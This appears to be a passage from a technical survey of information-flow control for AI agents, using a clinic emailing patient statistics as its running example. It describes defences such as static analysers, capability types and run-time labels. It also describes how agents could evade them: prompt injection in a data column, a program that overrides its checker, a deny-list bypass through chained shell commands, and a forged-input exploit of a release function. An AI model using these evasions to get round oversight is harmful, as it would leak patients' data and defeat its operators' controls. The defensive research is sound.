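The proof uses two lemmas. By Simple Security, an expression with a given label reads only variables with that label or a lower one. By Confinement, a command that passes under a given pc label writes only to variables with that label or a higher one. Now take two runs that start with the same public data but different secrets, and suppose both end.

An assignment to a secret variable does not change the public data, so that case needs no further proof. The rules require an assignment to a public variable to use a public expression. Simple Security guarantees that this expression reads only public variables, so it has the same value in both runs.

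If a conditional's condition is public, both runs take the same branch, and the same argument applies to the commands inside it. If the condition is secret, the runs may take different branches, but by Confinement neither branch writes to a public variable, so the public data stays the same in both runs. Loops work the same way, one repetition at a time. An induction over the steps of the execution extends the result to whole programs. Volpano and Smith's *A Type-Based Approach to Program Security* gives a version for a language with procedures.

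The proof also justified a rule that lets a program create a temporary public variable inside a branch on a secret, even though the variable's starting value then depends on the secret. This is harmless because Confinement prevents code in that branch from writing to a public variable outside it.

### What the rules reject and what they miss

Some harmless programs fail the check. For example:

```
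msg = p.diagnosis
msg = "The report is ready"
send_email(partner, msg)
```

The program never emails the diagnosis, because the second line overwrites it. But `msg` has one label for the whole program. If that label is ∅, the first line fails the check, and if it is {diagnosis}, the email does. Using a different name for the second message fixes this. *SPA* applies a similar rule to an agent's plan, where each step's label is the join of the program-counter label and the labels of the step's inputs. It relabels a variable whenever a step writes to it, so reusing `msg` should not cause a false alarm.

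The theorem covers a very small language, with whole numbers, assignments, conditionals, loops and temporary variables. Every additional feature needs its own rule. Errors are one example:

```
try:
    x = 1 / (p.diagnosis != "diabetes")
    send_email(partner, "Good morning")
except ZeroDivisionError:
    pass
```

Python treats a false comparison as zero, so the division fails if the patient has diabetes, and the program skips the email. The program has no conditional on a secret, so the four rules above would allow the email. Smith describes several remedies. Jif, a version of Java with flow labels, forbids writing to public variables after a command that might fail because of a secret. Smith and a colleague preferred to change the language so that a faulty array operation has no effect, which allows more programs to pass.

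A bigger problem for the clinic is that the rules, like the bare lattice, provide no way to permit a release such as the regional counts. A programmer could add a declassification command, but Volpano and colleagues point out that their theorem no longer holds once a language has one. The command would be especially risky in agent code, because a model that can write `declassify(counts)` can also write `declassify(rows)`. The clinic needs to decide which operations make data safe to release and keep that decision out of the agent's program.

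### Running a program on policies instead of data

PrivAnalyzer, the checker inside PrivGuard, analyses programs before they run. It uses abstract interpretation, which means running a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. Each description, or abstract value, stands for every real value that fits it. For example, an abstract table might record only that all its ages lie in the range [18, ∞), so it stands for every possible table of adults.

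Suppose a program keeps patients aged 18 and over in one branch, and patients aged 16 and over in the other. The analyser runs both branches and keeps the wider range, [16, ∞), so the requirement to exclude minors is still unmet. Wang and colleagues prove for a small language of table operations, using the filter requirement as their example, that this method is sound:

eval(ρ, e) ∈ γ(eval♯(α(ρ), e))

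Here *e* is a program and ρ is its real input. The function α turns that input into an abstract one. The function eval runs the program on the real input, eval♯ runs it on the abstract input, and γ gives all the real tables that an abstract table stands for. The formula means that the real result is always one of the tables that the abstract result stands for.

Writing an abstract interpreter for all of Python would be a large job, so PrivAnalyzer uses the standard interpreter and replaces the data libraries with look-alikes. Pandas, the most common Python library for tables, represents a table as an object called a DataFrame. PrivAnalyzer's DataFrame has the same methods but holds a policy instead of rows, and each method removes the requirements that the real operation would satisfy. Wang and colleagues call these replacement methods function summaries, and had written 380 of them. A summary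 describes only what a function does to the policy, so PrivAnalyzer does not have to analyse the library's own code. Pandas has about 327,000 lines of code and TensorFlow has about 2.5 million, some of them in languages other than Python.

PrivAnalyzer runs loops over constants as written. For loops over data, it uses a technique called widening, which substitutes a safe overestimate so that the analysis always finishes. If a function has no summary, PrivAnalyzer treats it as satisfying none of the policy's requirements. A missing summary may therefore cause a false alarm, but should not cause a leak.

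Now suppose the clinic's agent writes its program with pandas and forgets the rule about groups of at least 20:

```
rows   = read_table("patients")
cases  = rows[(rows.age >= 18) & (rows.diagnosis == "diabetes")]
counts = cases.groupby("region").size()
send_email(partner, counts)
```

The policy for the research partner has four requirements. PrivAnalyzer attaches them to `rows` and removes them as the program meets them:

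| Line | What it achieves | Requirements left |
|---|---|---|
| `rows` | Loads the table | ROLE, SCHEMA, FILTER, PRIVACY |
| `cases` | Excludes minors | ROLE, SCHEMA, PRIVACY |
| `counts` | Removes names, leaving only permitted columns | ROLE, PRIVACY |
| `send_email` | Names a recipient with the right role | PRIVACY Aggregation(20) |

The last entry is the residual policy, so the email must not go out. PrivGuard would encrypt the counts, store them with the residual policy attached, and return that policy to whoever submitted the program. The agent could then submit a second program, `counts[counts >= 20]`, which meets the remaining requirement. This suits agents, which tend to work in small steps. A false alarm is also less of a problem when a model can read what is missing and try again. However, an agent that keeps rewriting its program until it passes may also find a gap in the summaries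 by accident.

The clinic added a minimum group size to PrivGuard's syntax. Without it, counting alone would have satisfied the policy. The clinic would also need a summary to replace `send_email` during the check, because PrivAnalyzer executes the program's ordinary commands and could otherwise send a message.

Some omissions cannot be repaired later. If the agent had not excluded minors before counting, it could not have done so afterwards, because the counts contain no ages. PrivAnalyzer raises an alarm when an operation destroys values still needed to meet a requirement.

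### How PrivAnalyzer performed, and against whom

Wang and colleagues tested PrivAnalyzer on 23 programs from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-analysis contests. The programs were 50 to 561 lines long and did tasks such as detecting fraud and predicting which customers would leave a bank. The researchers wrote a suitable policy for each program, ran the analysis and confirmed by hand that every result was correct.

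Most analyses took one or two seconds. The slowest took 6.84 seconds, and the three slowest programs all used many conditionals. The analysis added 0.02% to the total time for one program that ran for five and a half hours. The largest relative increase was 36%, for a program that ran for 13 seconds. With a million simulated users, each with their own privacy preferences, the whole PrivGuard system added less than 150 seconds, of which the analysis took less than 10.

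These results show that the method can handle real data-analysis code quickly. They are weaker evidence about false alarms, because the researchers chose each policy while looking at the program, whereas the clinic's agent will write programs for a policy that already exists.

PrivGuard's more serious limitation is that Wang and colleagues assume analysts are "honest but reckless", meaning that they may break the rules by accident but do not try to. PrivAnalyzer is itself a Python library, so a malicious program could replace its filter-checking function with one that always reports success. Checking for suspicious language features before loading the program would help, but Python has too many of them for this to reliably catch every attack.

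The assumption holds when an agent forgets a filter, but not when a prompt injection has steered it, because the attacker may have designed the program to evade the check. Smith draws a similar distinction between helping programmers write secure software and stopping malicious software. The second task is much harder because the analysis must be fully automatic, cannot rely on any declassification in the code, and often has to work from the compiled program alone. The clinic does not have this last problem, since it has the source code of the programs its agent writes.

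### Searching a graph of the whole program

PrivAnalyzer suits short scripts that rely on a few libraries. Agents also modify large applications, where the code that handles personal data may be spread over many files. *Paralegal* (Adam, Zech and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker for such applications written in Rust.

Paralegal turns the program into a dependence graph. Each node is a value at a particular point in the program, and an arrow between two nodes means that the second value depends on the first. Data arrows represent explicit flows and control arrows represent implicit ones. Developers attach markers such as `user_data` or `deletes` to the types and functions they describe. Privacy engineers write policies that refer only to the markers, and Paralegal checks each policy by looking for paths in the graph.

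A policy can forbid a path, or allow one only if it passes through a certain kind of node. The clinic could require that diagnoses reach an email only through a function that counts patients and drops small groups. A policy can also require a path to exist, which suits duties such as deletion. Adam and colleagues illustrate this with Plume, a blogging application that deleted a user's posts but not their comments when the user closed their account. Their policy required every type of user data to flow into a deletion function.

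Writing that policy took two attempts. In Plume, one function prepares a deletion request and another carries out requests of every kind, so neither could correctly be marked `deletes`. The revised policy requires each type of user data to reach a function that prepares a deletion, and the result to reach the function that executes it. Paralegal then found no such path for comments. Detecting this requires a graph with separate nodes for the different parts of a record. If posts and comments had shared a node, deleting the posts would have made the comments appear deleted too.

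Adam and colleagues applied Paralegal to eight Rust applications of 1,600 to 199,000 lines of code. They wrote 11 policies and marked between 4 and 145 places in each application. Paralegal found five bugs that developers had already fixed and two new ones, both in the social network Lemmy. One let users write to deleted communities. Lemmy's developers had already noticed this problem at five entry points, and Paralegal found 16 more. The other let banned moderators unban themselves.

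They also compared three approaches on the same 11 policies:

| Approach | Policies attempted | Enforced | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic IFC | 11 | 6, of which 4 needed code changes | Cannot require that data be deleted |
| CodeQL | 8 | 3, plus 1 for some versions of the code | Missing models of libraries and gaps in the analysis |
| Paralegal | 11 | 11 | Needs markers and sometimes small code changes |

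CodeQL, GitHub's code-search tool, did not support Rust, so Adam and colleagues translated the relevant code into C++ and left out two applications that were too large. The comparison favours Paralegal somewhat, since its developers chose the policies and made the translations. The result for IFC depends less on such choices, because four of its five failures involved a duty to delete data or let it expire, which noninterference cannot express.

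### When an extra arrow hides a bug

Paralegal is designed to include a dependency that does not exist rather than omit a real one. A false dependency can only cause a false alarm when a policy forbids a flow, but it can hide a violation when a policy requires one. For example, if data must reach a deletion function, Paralegal may find a path there that no run ever takes. Adam and colleagues therefore say that Paralegal's soundness depends on the policy, and recommend treating it as a bug finder, since passing its checks does not prove that a program complies.

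Paralegal's dependency graph is guaranteed to contain every real dependency only for code without Rust's `unsafe` blocks, where programmers bypass some of the compiler's checks. Paralegal may also miss a dependency that passes through something outside the program. For example, if the agent's code saved the diagnoses to a file and another line read them back, the graph might not connect the write to the read.

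False alarms were rare in the tests. When Paralegal analysed only each project's own code, it raised one, in an advertising service called Contile. A more detailed analysis removed it and took 0.3 seconds longer. Mistaken policies were a bigger problem. In the database Atomic, Paralegal rejected code that the developers had already fixed, because the researchers had overlooked how it sets permissions on new records. In a second case, they had misunderstood what the developers of mCaptcha, a service that tells people from bots, had promised their users. Such alarms still have some value, and the conversation about mCaptcha helped its developers find a related bug.

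Six of the eight applications took under 2.2 seconds to check, and the slowest took 22.5. Including all their libraries raised the longest time to 94 seconds. This is fast enough to check each change an agent makes before anyone accepts it.

### Who writes the labels and library models

Smith's survey lists two mature languages with information-flow types, Jif and Flow Caml, but concludes that the technique has had little practical impact. He attributes this mainly to noninterference being too strict, but labelling a program also takes work. Type inference reduces that work, because a programmer can label only the variables that matter and let the compiler infer the rest. One reason to make labels form a lattice is that inference is then efficient. For arbitrary orderings the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

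Markers appear to need little upkeep. Adam and colleagues checked 936 versions of Atomic, covering nearly three years of development, against the same unchanged policy. Only two changes affected a marker, and only one of those required a developer to do anything.

Library models take more work. CodeQL's developers maintain a large collection by hand, and its users must write their own for any other library. Paralegal avoids much of this work because Rust's function signatures show which inputs a function may change. Python's do not, so PrivAnalyzer needs an expert to write each summary. Wang and colleagues found that 194 of 200 randomly chosen Kaggle programs used NumPy, a library for numerical work, and 193 used pandas, so a modest set of summaries can cover much of the library code such programs use. But an error in a summary can let a program break a rule undetected. For example, if the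 summary for renaming a column fails to update the policy, a program can evade a rule about diagnoses by renaming the diagnosis column first.

Language models could take over some of this work. In *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026) had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 write models of functions in six projects written in Go. Each function model lists which inputs can reach which outputs. For a function that logs a web request, the model might list only one flow, from the request to the log.

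A separate checker then tries to prove the model sound. It lists every flow the model leaves out and looks for a simple reason why each is impossible, for example that the function never reads the input or never changes the output. If that fails, the checker examines the function's own code. For the other functions called there, it works out the loosest models that would still rule out the flow, then checks those models in turn.

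The agent wrote 97 models, which covered 2,535 functions because some models applied to many versions of the same operation. The checker proved the models sound for 93% of the functions and failed to for about 5%. The other 2% passed but used language features that weaken the proof. Three of the six projects had been too large to analyse within 30 minutes. With the models, each took less than four minutes, including the check, and the models caused no new false alarms.

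The 93% figure overstates the agent's skill. For more than 2,000 of the functions, the agent chose the most cautious model possible, in which every input reaches every output, and such a model cannot be unsound. The checker also ignores implicit flows and assumes that the existing models of Go's standard library are correct. Still, the experiment suggests that models of this kind do not have to be reliable to be useful. As long as the clinic uses only the models the checker has approved, a wrong guess just wastes some time.

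Choosing the sources and sinks is harder to automate safely. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) points out that real projects often have undocumented inputs and outputs, which cause both missed bugs and false alarms. It proposes having a language model suggest sources and sinks from a project's functions, change history and documentation, and checking the suggestions symbolically. Someone at the clinic still has to confirm facts that can't be determined from the code alone, such as whether a column contains diagnoses or whether an address belongs to the research partner. This is manageable if every program the agent writes reaches the patients' data through `read_table` and the outside world through `send_email`, because staff can then label those two functions once. The task becomes much larger if the agent's code can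 also open files or network connections itself.

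## The case for making agents write in a type-checked language

Many of the problems with checking the clinic's agent come from Python. A Python program can open files and network connections from almost anywhere, replace the checker's own functions, and call libraries that nobody has described to the analyser. The clinic would have to accept these problems if it were checking years of existing Python, but its agent writes a new program for every request. The clinic could therefore tell the agent to use a language whose compiler rejects programs that leak data.

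Programmers who adopted older information-flow languages, such as Jif or Flow Caml, had to learn the language and move their existing code into it. An agent can switch languages as soon as someone edits its instructions, as long as the model knows the new language well enough.

Most work on agent safety tries to make the model trustworthy, but Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, want to make the programming language it writes in safe. They assume that the model may be cooperating with an attacker. A compiler applies the same rules to a program whether the model that wrote it was careful, confused or hostile. They accept that leading models already resist many attacks, but they expect organisations to run hundreds or thousands of agents with little supervision, where even simple mistakes are likely to cause serious vulnerabilities.

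Coding agents commonly rely on a weaker safeguard that compares each shell command with a list of forbidden patterns. *Language-Based Agent Control* gives two examples of how this fails. In March 2026, Claude Code had a bug that made it check only the first of several commands joined by `&&` against its deny list, so the others got past. Pattern matching also can't determine what a command will do if it starts a Python interpreter and gives it a line of code to run.

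### Capabilities in types

Odersky and colleagues built a system called TACIT, short for Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types. The agent writes short programs in Scala 3, a general-purpose language, and submits them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. The Scala compiler checks each program, and if it passes, TACIT runs it and returns the output to the agent. The program can access files, the network and other programs only through a small library.

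The library controls that route with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable program value that code needs to express a particular action. To write to a file, for example, the agent's code needs a value that stands for that file. Capabilities date from the 1960s, but most systems check them only when a program runs. An experimental feature of Scala 3 called capture checking also records them in types, so the compiler can determine which capabilities each part of a program can use.

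Suppose `f` is a file. A function that takes some text and writes it to `f` has this type:

```scala
String ->{f} Unit
```

The function takes a `String`, returns no useful result (`Unit`), and may use `f`. The part in braces is the capture set, which must include every capability the function uses and may include others. A function of type `String -> Unit` is pure, meaning its capture set is empty. It can compute, but it can't write, print or send anything. The compiler accepts a pure function wherever a program expects one with capabilities, but not the other way round.

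Odersky and colleagues identify three properties that a language needs for this to protect data:

- Code cannot forge a capability or hide that it uses one.
- Every action that matters for safety requires a capability, except for a few that the system contains at run time.
- Types can specify that a particular computation uses only certain capabilities, or none.

Full Scala lacks the first property, because some of its features bypass the type checker. TACIT therefore restricts agents to a subset called safe mode, which leaves those features out.

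### The clinic's table in TACIT

TACIT keeps secret data in a wrapper called `Classified`. Its most important method is `map`:

```scala
class Classified[T] {
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
}
```

A `Classified[T]` contains a value of type `T` that the agent's code cannot take out. The code can only pass a function to `map`, which applies it to the value and puts the result in a new wrapper. The single arrow in the function's type, `T -> U`, means that the function must be pure.

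Suppose the clinic provides a function `readPatients()`, which returns the table as a `Classified[List[Patient]]`, and a function `sendEmail`, which requires a network capability. The compiler accepts this program:

```scala
val cases = readPatients().map { rows =>
  rows.filter(p => p.age >= 18 && p.diagnosis == "diabetes")
}
val counts = cases.map { rows =>
  rows.groupBy(p => p.region)
    .map((region, group) => (region, group.size))
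    .filter((region, n) => n >= 20)
}
println(counts)
```

Both functions passed to `map` on the wrapper are pure because they only compute. PrivAnalyzer needed a hand-written summary of every library function, but `filter` and `groupBy` need none here because the compiler can check that they use no capabilities.

The compiler rejects this one:

```scala
requestNetwork(Set("mailserver")) {
  readPatients().map { rows =>
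    sendEmail(partner, rows.toString)
  }
}
```

The function inside `map` uses the network capability `net`, so its type is `List[Patient] ->{net} Unit`, but `map` requires a function with an empty capture set. The compiler reports the mismatch, and the agent can use the error message to try again.

The same rule catches implicit flows without a program-counter label. If the code inside `map` sent a harmless greeting only when a patient had diabetes, the compiler would still reject it for using `net`. Outside `map`, the agent's code can't branch on a diagnosis, because a test on classified data gives a `Classified[Boolean]` and Scala's `if` requires a plain `Boolean`.

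The call to `requestNetwork` creates a capability for the listed hosts, passes it to the block of code in braces, and withdraws it when the block ends. If the agent tries to keep the capability by returning a function that sends an email later, the compiler rejects this too, because the function's type would include `net`, which does not exist outside the block. The compiler also rejects a call to `requestNetwork` inside `map`, because opening a connection requires a capability of its own. File access works the same way, with `requestFileSystem` granting access to one folder. The compiler can't determine where every file path leads, so TACIT checks paths when the program runs.

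Errors also need a run-time check. The type rules in the previous section missed a program that leaked a diagnosis by using a failed division to skip an email when a patient had diabetes. TACIT catches errors in agent code and turns them into ordinary values, which it can put in the wrapper like any other result. An error in processing one patient's record then doesn't leak information by stopping the program.

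### What the agent sees

The last line of the accepted program prints the counts. TACIT has two output channels, one that returns text to the agent's model and one that only the user can read. Ordinary values look the same on both. For a classified value, the user sees the contents and the model receives `Classified(****)`. Clinic staff can therefore read the regional counts without revealing them to the model that wrote the program. If they ask a follow-up question, the agent can still use `counts` in its next program, but the data remains wrapped, and any network access from the previous program has ended.

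Some tasks require a language model to read the table. In the free-text diagnosis column, for example, one patient's entry might be "diabetes" and another's "T2DM". For these tasks, TACIT offers a function called `chat`, which sends classified text to a second model that the clinic trusts, usually one on its own computers. The reply is also classified. The second model has no tools, and the operator must ensure that it doesn't retain what it reads.

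This arrangement also helps against the injected instruction in the diagnosis column, because the rows never reach the agent's main model. The second model might still follow the instruction and return a false answer, but it could not send an email. TACIT does not keep text outside the wrapper, such as a web page, away from the main model. An instruction in that text can influence the next program, but the program still has to pass the compiler.

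So far, only the staff can see the counts, but the request was to send them to a research partner. The wrapper's `reveal` method takes the contents out, but it requires a capability that the agent lacks. A later version of the project's documentation, Glama's *TACIT*, describes a function that sends classified data directly to a permitted host. That would be too permissive for the clinic, because it restricts who receives the data but not what form the data takes. If the partner's server were a permitted host, the agent could send it the whole table.

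The clinic would have to write its own release function:

```scala
def releaseCounts(cases: Classified[List[Patient]]): Map[String, Int]
```

This function would take the patient records out of the wrapper, remove minors, count the rest by region, drop any region with fewer than 20, and return ordinary numbers that the agent can email. It performs the declassification in the patients' policy, using code that the agent can call but cannot change.

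### The expected type as a policy

*Language-Based Agent Control* starts from the same idea but uses Haskell, whose types already distinguish pure computation from actions with side effects. A Haskell function that reads a file or uses the network has `IO` in its type, and so does any program that runs such a function, however deeply the call is nested.

ELBA, the system in that paper, adds one function to Haskell:

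```haskell
agent :: Defs -> Prompt -> t
```

A developer calls ELBA with a prompt and a list of definitions that the model may use. The result can have any type `t`, which the surrounding code determines. When execution reaches the call, ELBA asks the model for a Haskell program and checks that its type is `t`. ELBA runs the program if the check succeeds, and otherwise returns the error to the model for another attempt.

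The expected type thus becomes the policy. For example, suppose a calculator's result must have type `Int`, a whole number. If a user asked it to delete every file on the server and then compute a factorial, the model might write that program. But the deletion would give the program an `IO` type, so ELBA would refuse to run it.

Most agents need to do more than compute. A developer can define a new type of action that covers only what a task requires. The paper's main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries from the DBLP database of computer science papers. The clinic could do something similar:

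```haskell
readPatients :: ClinicIO Table
countCases   :: String -> Table -> Report
sendReport   :: Partner -> Report -> ClinicIO ()

agent clinicLib "Send the partner diabetes cases by region" :: ClinicIO ()
```

The last line requires a program of type `ClinicIO ()`, which can perform only the actions the clinic has defined. Haskell's standard function for writing files has an `IO` type, so a program that calls it fails the check.

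`Table` and `Report` are abstract types, meaning that only the clinic's library can see how they are built. Agent code can hold a `Report` and pass it on, but can get one only from `countCases`, which removes minors and small groups. A model that skipped the analysis and made up "North: 41" could not turn it into a `Report`, though it could still ask for the wrong disease.

In the bibliography example, the abstract type `Trusted` protects only integrity. The entries are public, so the agent can read them freely. To protect diagnoses as well, the clinic has to leave out any function that would turn a `Table` into ordinary text.

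The generated program can itself call `agent`, so ELBA can look at one result before deciding what to do next, as most agents do. If a `ClinicIO` program calls a sub-agent to perform an action, Haskell infers that the sub-agent's program must also have a `ClinicIO` type. The parent can set a stricter type, such as one that allows no actions, but not a looser one.

### Reusing LIO for labels

A developer can also use an existing security library. ELBA uses LIO for information-flow control, a Haskell library that researchers have developed and proved properties about since 2011. LIO's labels cover both confidentiality and integrity.

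LIO keeps one current label for a whole computation, not one for each variable. Reading data raises the current label to its join with the data's label. Before any write, LIO checks that the current label may flow to the destination. If the clinic's agent read the table and then tried to email the partner, LIO would block the email, even if the message used nothing from the table.

A rising current label would soon block most useful work, so LIO has a function, `toLabeled`, that runs part of a program separately. The current label rises inside that part but returns to its old value afterwards, and the result comes back in a labelled container. A sub-agent could read the free-text diagnoses inside `toLabeled` and return a labelled summary. The main agent could then pass the summary, without reading it, to a function that checks its label. The sub-agent can keep using tools as long as its current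 label permits each action.

LIO checks labels while the program runs. Haskell's type checker guarantees only that the agent's code performs every action through LIO, so the code cannot avoid those checks. A program can compile and still stop halfway with a label error, so ELBA lacks one of the main benefits of static analysis, which is finding information-flow errors before the program runs.

### Why the surrounding program must be in the same language

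*Language-Based Agent Control* includes a theorem about what happens to a language's guarantees when programs can call agents. Write *e* for a program, *t* for its type, and traces(*e*) for the set of all sequences of visible actions it can perform. Suppose the types of some language guarantee a property *P*:

⊢ e : t   ⟹   P(traces(e))

If *e* has type *t*, its traces satisfy *P*. By the theorem, adding `agent` to the language preserves this property. The theorem treats the model as a black box that may return any program, so the guarantee does not depend on the model's behaviour.

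The proof replaces every call to `agent` with an ordinary function. This function gets a program from the model, checks its type, and runs it if it passes. Programs from the model may contain further agent calls, so each call has a limit on how deeply it can nest. A call with a limit of zero fails. The proof handles higher limits by induction. The result is a program without agent calls that has the same type and the same traces as the original. The language already guarantees *P* for that program, so *P* holds for the original too.

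This replacement requires the code around the agent to be in the same language. Suppose the clinic ran ELBA's programs from a Python script that saved each result to a log collected by a cloud service. The Haskell part could satisfy its type while the script leaked its output. The theorem would not cover the two together, because they would not form a single typed program. In ELBA, the retry logic, the loops and the code that combines results are all Haskell, so the type checker examines them along with the agent's code.

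TACIT doesn't have this requirement. It checks only the programs that the agent submits, and works with existing agents such as Claude Code. Classified data reaches those agents only in redacted form, so their own code does not have to be trustworthy. This holds only if they have no other way to get the data. The project's documentation on GitHub, lampepfl's *TACIT*, recommends turning off an agent's built-in tools for files, commands and the network. If the clinic left them on, Claude Code could open the patient table with its own file reader, and the Scala compiler would not check the request.

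### An agent call as a gap in a program

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the group behind TACIT, brings ELBA's whole-program approach to Scala. A developer leaves a gap in a program by writing `agent[T](task)`, where `T` is the type of value that belongs there. When execution reaches the gap, a model writes code to fill it. LACUNA compiles that code as if the developer had written it there, so the code can use the variables and functions available at that point.

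LACUNA accepts or rejects the code as a whole. In one example, a program with a balance of 100 requests code that subtracts 50 and returns the new balance as a number. The model's first line subtracts 50, but its second returns text. An ordinary Python interpreter would run the first line before any problem appeared. LACUNA rejects both lines, so the balance remains 100. For the clinic, this prevents an agent from sending two of five emails and then failing because of a type error. It doesn't help with code that compiles but fails later for another reason.

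In LACUNA, the position of the gap also determines the agent's permissions, because the model may use whatever is in scope there, whereas in ELBA the developer lists the definitions that the model may use. With LACUNA's capture checking turned on, the clinic could place one gap where the code can read the table but has no network capability, and another where it can send a finished report but not read the table.

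LACUNA also removes a limitation of TACIT's wrapper. In TACIT, the main model has to write the function for `map` before anyone has looked at the data. That is difficult for free text, because the model doesn't know which spellings and abbreviations to expect. In LACUNA, the function can contain another gap, for a trusted local model to fill:

```scala
val cases = readPatients().map { rows =>
  local.agent[List[Patient]]("keep the adults with diabetes")
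}
```

The main model writes these lines without access to the patient records. When the program runs, the local model reads the records and writes code to suit them. LACUNA compiles that code inside `map`, so the code must also be pure. An instruction hidden in a patient's record might change which patients the local model selects, but the selection stays in the wrapper.

### How much each system proves

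Odersky and colleagues state that tracking capabilities in this way guarantees noninterference. In the clinic example, suppose the same model writes the same program for two runs, on tables that differ only in one adult's diagnosis. Code outside the wrapper cannot examine the table, so it behaves identically in both runs. Code inside the wrapper may compute different results, but it is pure and cannot affect anything outside. The agent and the partner therefore see the same thing both times.

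Researchers have given computer-checked proofs that the type system underlying capture checking is sound. Odersky and colleagues note that a further proof is needed to show that safe mode delivers the properties it promises. Their claims also don't cover leaks through timing and termination. Calling `releaseCounts` deliberately breaks plain noninterference, so the clinic could claim at most that the partner learns nothing beyond what this function returns.

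ELBA's theorem is more general, but it only carries over properties that the host language already guarantees. The property *P* applies to a whole set of traces, so it can express noninterference, which compares several runs, as long as the traces record the secret inputs. For labels, the proof of security comes from LIO. The theorem also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Real models don't always do this, but a developer can ensure it by storing and reusing their answers.

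Zhao and colleagues offer no new theorem. LACUNA's guarantee is the soundness of the Scala compiler, which it applies to the model's code.

| System | What its developers can rely on | What must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT | Computer-checked proofs for the basic type system, with safe mode still unproved | Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the runtime, any trusted local model |
| ELBA | A theorem that carries over the host language's guarantees, and LIO's own proofs | Haskell compiler and interpreter, ELBA, LIO or the developer's own library |
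| LACUNA | The Scala compiler's guarantees | Scala compiler, the runtime, the surrounding program, any trusted local model |

Garby and colleagues prove a stronger result for LLMbda, since their noninterference proof covers the calls to language models themselves, but TACIT and ELBA run on general-purpose languages with large existing libraries. Some typed languages for agents do not address information flow. In *ETAS*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove limits on which operations an agent can request and in what order. Their language could require human approval before every email, but it could not determine whether the email contains a diagnosis.

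All these systems protect confidentiality better than they protect the data from damage. Glama's *TACIT* warns that an agent can wrap any value and write it over a classified file. The clinic's agent could replace the patient table with invented rows unless the clinic turned off such writes.

### Who writes the interfaces

The compiler checks the agent's code against functions such as `readPatients` and `releaseCounts`, which somebody has to write correctly. A mistake in these functions can undo the protection without causing an error message. According to lampepfl's *TACIT*, a class that adds a new capability, such as access to a database, has to extend the built-in class `SharedCapability`. If the developer leaves that out, the compiler doesn't track the capability, and agent code can take it outside the block where it belongs.

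The developer also decides which data to wrap. Odersky and colleagues wrote travel-booking functions for AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks and attacks for agents. These functions return hotel reviews as classified data but passport and credit card numbers as ordinary text. This makes sense for those tests, where the danger is an instruction hidden in a review. The same functions would be a poor choice for keeping card numbers from the model's provider, but the compiler would accept them for either purpose.

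Even a function that looks right can be unsafe. The clinic's `releaseCounts` removes minors and drops small groups, but it accepts any list of patients in a wrapper, including one that the agent has altered:

```scala
val forged = readPatients().map { rows =>
  rows.filter(p => p.diagnosis == "diabetes")
    .flatMap(p => List.fill(20)(p.copy(age = 30, region = p.name)))
}
sendEmail(partner, releaseCounts(forged).toString)
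```

This program makes 20 copies of each patient with diabetes, sets every age to 30, and replaces the region with the patient's name. The function passed to `map` is pure, so the compiler accepts it. `releaseCounts` then finds 20 adults in each "region" and returns a list of everyone with diabetes, including the children.

The Haskell version avoids this because `Table` is abstract, so agent code can pass a table to `countCases` but cannot edit the rows first. Scala can hide a type's contents in the same way. The drawback is that the agent can release only the statistics the clinic planned for. If a partner asked for cases by age group, somebody would have to write and review another function.

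Odersky and colleagues reply that this takes little work. TACIT's reusable part is about 1,000 lines of Scala, which experts write once and all agents and fields can share. For each application, a developer adds a set of functions that mirror the agent's existing tool descriptions. The sets for airline and retail customer service took a few hundred lines each. Agents can help write these functions, and people review them before any agent runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* instead emphasises reusing an existing system. A developer who adopts LIO gets a label system that others have already studied and proved sound, and does not have to trust a new one.

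These replies are convincing for the shared parts, but less so for the functions specific to each application. A typical tool description lists a function's inputs and outputs but gives little information about who may see them. A developer who copies it into Scala must still make that decision, which is the most important one, and LIO cannot determine which statistics the patients agreed to release. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit in LACUNA, whose protection is only as tight as the scope the developer grants.

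Still, every approach to static analysis needs something similar, such as PrivAnalyzer's summaries or Paralegal's markers. With a typed language, the clinic could review three short functions once instead of reading every program the agent writes. It should spend most of the review on the function that releases the counts, asking what an attacker could do with each input that function accepts.

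## The case for tracking labels while the agent runs

Static checks and typed languages both need code to examine. The clinic's request suits them because a model can write the whole program before anyone opens the table. Suppose the staff member instead tells the agent, "Read the research partner's latest email and send them the counts they want." The partner might have asked for diabetes cases by region, asthma cases by age group or something the clinic has never sent before. Nobody can write the whole program for this request until the agent has read the email, so the agent has to take one step, look at the result and choose the next.

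Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define the difference between these requests formally. For each possible state *d* of the stored data, let S(d) be the set of tool-call sequences, each ending in a response, that solve the task. A task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for every state:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d

The original request qualifies, provided the agent can pass the counts from one tool to the next without reading them, but the new request doesn't. Costa and colleagues sorted the user tasks in AgentDojo this way and found that 5% of the office tasks and 44% of the banking tasks depended on the data, so the strength of the argument varies with the agent's job.

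ELBA and LACUNA check each new piece of code as it arrives, but some facts that a policy needs, such as who else received an email, exist only in the data. Run-time tracking attaches labels to the values themselves and checks each action just before it happens, when both the data and the recipient are available to the harness. However, a run-time monitor observes only the branch the program takes, so anyone building a run-time system has to decide what to do about implicit flows.

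### One label for the whole conversation

The harness adds every tool result to the conversation, so the simplest safe rule gives each of the model's replies the join of all the labels in the conversation so far. Costa and colleagues describe a basic agent that works this way, with two policies:

- An agent may take a consequential action only if the tool call and its arguments are trusted.
- An agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data.

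For the second policy, a confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read a value. The join of two such labels is their intersection, because only someone who may read both values may read a mixture of them. Here is the clinic's new request under these rules:

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff member's request | trusted, anyone | trusted, anyone |
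| Partner's email | untrusted, {staff, partner} | untrusted, {staff, partner} |
| Patient table, with free-text diagnoses | untrusted, {staff} | untrusted, {staff} |

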